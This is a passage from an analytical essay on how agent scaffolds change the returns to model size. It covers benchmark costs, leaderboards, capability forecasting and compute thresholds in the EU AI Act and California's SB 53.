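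The 27B model, Qwen3.6, finished the job at least once in every scaffold. It used 17,416 input tokens in Tau, a minimal scaffold, and 2,418,828 in Codex, 139 times as many. But the Codex run also used a different interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which sent descriptions of 44 GitHub tools with every request. Among successful runs that used only the command line, the highest token count was 18 times the lowest. Repeated runs of the same configuration typically differed by a factor of 1.5 and never by more than 5.4, so chance can't explain even the 18-fold difference.

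Alier Forment and colleagues conclude that the scaffold affected cost most for the smallest model, which has 27B parameters. This conclusion depends on the one Codex configuration. Without it, the 27B model's costs would vary 23-fold, about the same as the 24-fold range for GLM-5.2, a larger open model.

A single task can show that a 27B model is good enough for this kind of job and that a wasteful scaffold can make it expensive, but not that a stronger model has no advantage elsewhere. The researchers had discarded one version of the task as too easy and another because most agents couldn't do it. With the final version, 40 of 46 runs succeeded, which left little room for a better model to succeed more often. GitHub also has a mature command-line program that models can already use well, which favours a minimal scaffold. On an unfamiliar service, the tool descriptions might be worth their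 cost.

Scaffolds also differ widely in cost but little in success rate on more varied work. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. The number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, but each model's success rate differed by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks, across scaffolds. A scaffold that uses far more tokens could therefore easily cancel the savings from a smaller model.

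### Scaffolds built for one model

Developers often design a scaffold around a particular model. METR notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could also train Claude inside Claude Code and adapt each to the other, though they can't tell from their data whether it has. Such training might explain why Anthropic's version of programmatic tool calling worked better in LOCA-bench than the version built by the benchmark's researchers.

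When a scaffold is designed around one kind of model, comparisons in it reflect both each model's capability and its fit with the scaffold. Claude Code could exaggerate a new Claude model's lead over a small open model, and little-coder, which was designed around a small model's weaknesses, could hide a larger model's advantage. Even a simple loop may suit some models better than others. In METR's preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

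*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) reduced this problem by running each of three open models in each of three scaffolds on 65 tasks. DeepSeek came last in all three scaffolds, on average 12.7 points behind GLM and 9.3 behind Qwen. The scaffolds' averages differed by at most 3.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant. GLM and DeepSeek did best in OpenHands, while Qwen did best in Claude Code, so a scaffold built for one company's models can also suit another's.

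### Pairings that leaderboards leave out

Most leaderboards don't test the same set of models in each scaffold. Among the top entries on Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard, the GPT models run in Codex and the Claude models in Claude Code. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists Claude Code only with Claude models. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, compares Codex running a GPT model with Claude Code running Opus 4.5, so both the model and the scaffold differ.

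A leaderboard that shows each model only in its best scaffold can hide a large scaffold effect. Suppose models A and B come from different companies, and each scores 70% in its own company's scaffold and 50% in the other's. The leaderboard would show two scores of 70%, and the scaffold would seem not to matter, although switching scaffolds would lower either model's score by 20 points.

This problem may be worst for the newest models. Their developers can release a matching scaffold with them, and few people will pay to test an expensive model in a scaffold that seems unsuitable. The Princeton team spent $412 to run Opus 4.1 once through CORE-Bench in CORE-Agent, and has since stopped adding new models to its leaderboard. Published scores for a frontier model may fall within a narrow range because nobody has tried it in a bad scaffold.

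## What this means for forecasting AI capabilities

If larger models add little inside agents, that is weak evidence that AI progress will slow, even though developers have relied on bigger models for years. Predicting a slowdown from this finding requires three doubtful assumptions: that results from models up to 32B extend to the frontier, that parameter count drives progress, and that task success on a fixed benchmark is the right measure.

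### From 32B to the frontier

Most of the experiments that varied only size tested models no larger than 32B, and their results were mixed. Some tests of bigger models found a large benefit, including Zhou and colleagues' comparison of 30B and 355B models on hard software issues.

A method that does nothing for small models may still help large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses training improvements that help more as the amount of computation grows. In its hypothetical example, one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. Scaffolds may behave similarly. Liu's reflection block, for instance, lowered an 8B model's score but raised a 70B model's.

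Returns at the frontier could still be flat. The companies don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't check.

### Progress without more parameters

Even if extra size never helped, models could improve in other ways. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each combination of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. With training compute fixed at 10^19 operations, the newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and the newer designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. They also think that better designs helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure.

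Reinforcement learning has been another large source of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose training loss was roughly the same. They score 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Much of this 22-point gap came from reinforcement learning, and it equals about 16 months of progress, since the best score on the index has risen by about 16.6 points a year.

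*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) measures such gains across 19 open reasoning models with between 8B and a trillion parameters. Ivanov predicted each model's index score from its release date and its base model's cross-entropy loss (log-perplexity). Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the trend for the best open models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). So roughly half of the progress would have happened even if base models had stopped getting better at prediction. Ivanov isn't sure that this carries over to closed models.

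Size could still matter a lot for the other half, and the two halves may not be independent. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text. If so, reinforcement learning may run out of things to improve unless base models get better too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Nobody has settled this, but flat returns to size would slow progress only if developers couldn't make up the loss by spending the money elsewhere.

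### When a benchmark fills up

Progress on a fixed benchmark has to slow eventually because scores can't exceed 100%. Claude Opus 5 is already within 3 points of that limit on SWE-bench Verified. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, has no upper limit.

But the reliability of a time horizon estimate depends on the tasks used to measure it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too low. The 95% interval for METR's estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

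Benchmarks can also make progress look too fast, since they favour work that a program can check. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast of how well agents will repair code may therefore be of little use in predicting how well they will choose research directions.

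### Forecasting from general ability

Forecasters have tried several ways to deal with the fact that an agent's score depends on more than its model's size. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, put a measure of general ability between training compute and agent performance. In simplified form, their two equations are

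S = θ log C + ν

σ⁻¹(E) = βS + α

C is training compute, and S is the model's general ability, calculated from ordinary benchmarks such as MMLU. E is the error rate on the task being predicted, and σ⁻¹ converts it from a 0-to-1 scale to one without limits. All model families share β and α, but each has its own θ and ν because some developers get more ability out of the same compute.

Across 77 base models from 21 families, one number per model accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, and three accounted for about 97%. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, with programming ability mattering most to the prediction. Extrapolating from weaker models can therefore work, but this prediction relied on measured ability rather than parameter counts.

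The equations have no term for the scaffold, so β and α include the effect of whatever scaffolds the benchmark used. A new scaffold that helps every model equally on this scale would change only α, while one that flattens or steepens returns would change β. A forecaster would have to test several models in the new scaffold to find out whether β had changed.

### A forecast for January 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues dealt with scaffolds by making two forecasts. They predicted a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers.

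Pimpale and colleagues used release dates because companies had mostly stopped publishing training compute. Dates also worked better in tests on past frontier models, where the typical error was 9.5 percentage points with dates and 19.7 with compute. A date is a useful stand-in for everything that improves over time, including data and training methods. It works less well for models behind the frontier. When the researchers predicted scores for all models directly, the error was 14.6 points with dates and 10.2 with compute.

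For the lower forecast, they ran 17 models in their own simple scaffold, which had a command line, Python and a file editor. For the higher one, they added the best public results, many from scaffolds built for the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, so the two forecasts were far apart:

| SWE-bench Verified | Simple scaffold | Best scaffolds |
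|---|---|---|
| Forecast score in January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Forecast date for a score of 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |

The higher forecast was slightly too optimistic about January. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 at its release in November 2025. The lower forecast was far too pessimistic. By September 2026, three models had passed 96% in mini-SWE-agent, which is even simpler than the scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues used. That was at least 16 months before the date forecast for 90%.

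Newer models may have learned to do on their own what once required elaborate scaffolds. They also reason at much greater length, and Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left this out. Either way, the error came from using early 2025 models' results in a simple scaffold to predict how quickly later models would improve in one.

### Converting a scaffold into training compute

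*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures the benefit of tools, prompts and scaffolds by how much extra training compute would give the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a tool, and a model without the tool needs compute C′ to reach the same score, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

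Their first example is Toolformer, a 6.7B model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175B GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that the gain on these tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

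That estimate is probably too high. The definition uses the least compute that would reach the score, and GPT-3 used more than necessary because it had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Under the corrected loss formula, a model with about 41B parameters and 780 billion training tokens would have reached the same loss with around 60% of the compute. This lowers the minimum gain to about 12, which is still large.

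Davidson and colleagues estimated that an agent scaffold called LATS had a gain of more than 10 on the programming problems in HumanEval, though it made each answer about 80 times as expensive. Most of the techniques they examined had gains above 5. These figures apply to particular tests, whereas more training compute tends to help with nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues also based their estimates on other teams' experiments, and they don't have high confidence in any single estimate.

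They don't know how the gains change as models grow. A scaffold raises the returns to training compute if its gain grows with compute, and lowers them if its gain shrinks. They note that step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more, and that many techniques work only once a model is large enough.

### What current trends measure

Recent trends show no sign of a slowdown. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. That is close to Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours, but METR has since added harder tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

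The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

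Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also finds acceleration in three of the four measures it examines: its Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and a set of maths tests. Progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among non-reasoning models. The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, but it had only about a year of earlier results to compare with.

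None of this disproves flattening, because none of these trends isolates parameter count. The models differ in training data, reinforcement learning and length of reasoning, and the companies don't disclose the models' sizes. Epoch AI notes that it can't separate the effects of several of these changes because they arrived within a few months of each other. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. This would fit a single cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, that reached the two companies at different times.

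METR attributes Anthropic's recent progress to a different cause. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that this progress roughly doubled in speed, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase probably comes from AI doing research. Outsiders can't easily judge between the two explanations because, as METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Neither explanation depends on models having more parameters.

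### The drop in OpenAI's training loss

Training loss is closer to what the original scaling laws describe. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

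More parameters alone probably can't explain the drop. In the corrected loss formula, a 100B model's limited size adds about 0.07 to its loss, so even an infinitely large model trained on the same data would account for less than half of the 0.156 drop. This is only a rough check, because the formula's constants come from different text and much smaller models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of OpenAI's progress came from larger training runs.

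The timing may be partly a coincidence. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its base models for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. If so, larger models could account for part of the drop, but the recent rate wouldn't last.

Loss and capability have also moved separately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable. In 2026 there was a break in the loss, but according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers found no matching break in the capability indexes. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use long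 outputs, which helps on benchmarks but doesn't affect the loss.

Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a base model's loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed most of the progress from 2023 to 2025 and might now expect too much progress.

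### How a forecast would go wrong

The invented success rates from the first section show how each pattern would mislead a forecaster. A 4B model completes 20% of tasks alone and 50% in a scaffold, and a 40B model completes 45% alone. To predict the 40B model's success rate in the scaffold, the forecaster adds its 25-point lead without a scaffold to the 4B model's 50% and gets 75%.

| Case | Forecast for 40B agent | Actual result | Error | Scaffold's gain at 4B | Scaffold's gain at 40B |
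|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | 75% | 65% | 10 points too high | 16× | 6× |
| Steepening | 75% | 85% | 10 points too low | 16× | 40× |
| Reversal | 75% | 40% | 35 points too high | 16× | 0.6× |

The last two columns give the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain, assuming that every tenfold increase in parameters adds 25 points to a model without a scaffold. Without the scaffold, the 4B model would need 16 times as many parameters, about 63B, to reach 50%. If the training data stays the same, training compute rises in proportion to parameters, so the same multiples apply to compute. A forecaster who assumed the scaffold was always worth 16 times the compute would also predict 75% and make the same three errors.

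If the gains from model size flatten, the forecast is too high for large agents. But a forecaster who looked only at parameter counts would also underestimate the small agent, which already does as well as a 63B model alone. They would predict that the best systems will reach a given level earlier than they actually will, and that cheap systems will reach it later. Underestimating cheap systems could be the more serious error for someone worried about misuse by people with little money.

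If scaffolds help larger models more, the forecast is too low, and the error could grow with each new generation of models. Tests of small models would give little warning, because a scaffold that looked like a modest improvement at 4B parameters would be worth 40 times the training compute at 40B.

If there is a reversal, the forecast is much too high for that scaffold but closer to what developers could achieve, because they could keep using the 4B agent, which scores 50%. Their best available system would then be 25 points below the forecast instead of 35. They would probably also look for a scaffold that suits the larger model, and finding one might eliminate the reversal.

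Scaffolds also improve over time, which raises actual results relative to any forecast that assumes a fixed scaffold. In the flattening case, a new scaffold that added 10 points to the large agent's score would cancel the forecast's whole error. Progress would look steady and the forecast would seem right about the returns to size, even though larger models were helping less.

### Laws that count training compute

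The same problem affects laws that use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, but not what a scaffold adds when someone uses the model.

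Small models are usually far below these thresholds. At six operations per parameter per token, a 32B model would have to train on 52 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold, and an 8B model on 208 trillion. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion, about 7% of that. If a scaffold improves performance on some dangerous task as much as ten times the training compute would, a model trained with 10^24 operations could do that task as well as an unaided model at the EU threshold, and its developer would have none of the duties that come with systemic risk.

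If scaffolds help small models most, returns to model size flatten, and more of the dangerous abilities will appear in models below the thresholds, which the laws don't cover. If returns steepen because scaffolds help large models most, the greatest gains will go to models that the laws already cover.

Lower thresholds would cover more of these cases. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, so that protective measures apply before a model reaches a dangerous level on its own. They point out that far more people can afford to improve a finished model than to train one at the frontier. To allow for a tenfold gain, the EU would have to lower its threshold to 10^24 operations, which a 32B model reaches after training on about 5 trillion tokens. But that would put the same duties on many more developers, most of whose models pose little danger.

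Compute thresholds are still worth keeping despite this gap. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but the value of a scaffold becomes clear only afterwards and varies from task to task. Training compute also tends to raise ability on all kinds of tasks. And a law that applied to scaffolds directly would cover a great many people, because a scaffold can be as short as a hundred lines of Python.

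The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, based on criteria in the Act that include the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission can also change the threshold. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the state should update its definitions.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss. Such limits would account for better data and training methods, which let a developer build a stronger model with the same compute, but they still wouldn't cover gains from reinforcement learning and scaffolds. If Ivanov's estimate holds for closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could cheat, since a model that never writes the letter Z has infinitely bad perplexity but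 could still be extremely capable.

They support limits on loss anyway, because a partial rule can still help and others can add to it. The same reasoning applies to compute thresholds. Regulators could use them to decide which models to examine first, and also test some models below the threshold. Those tests would need strong scaffolds, or they could badly underestimate a model, as the first CORE-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.5 did.
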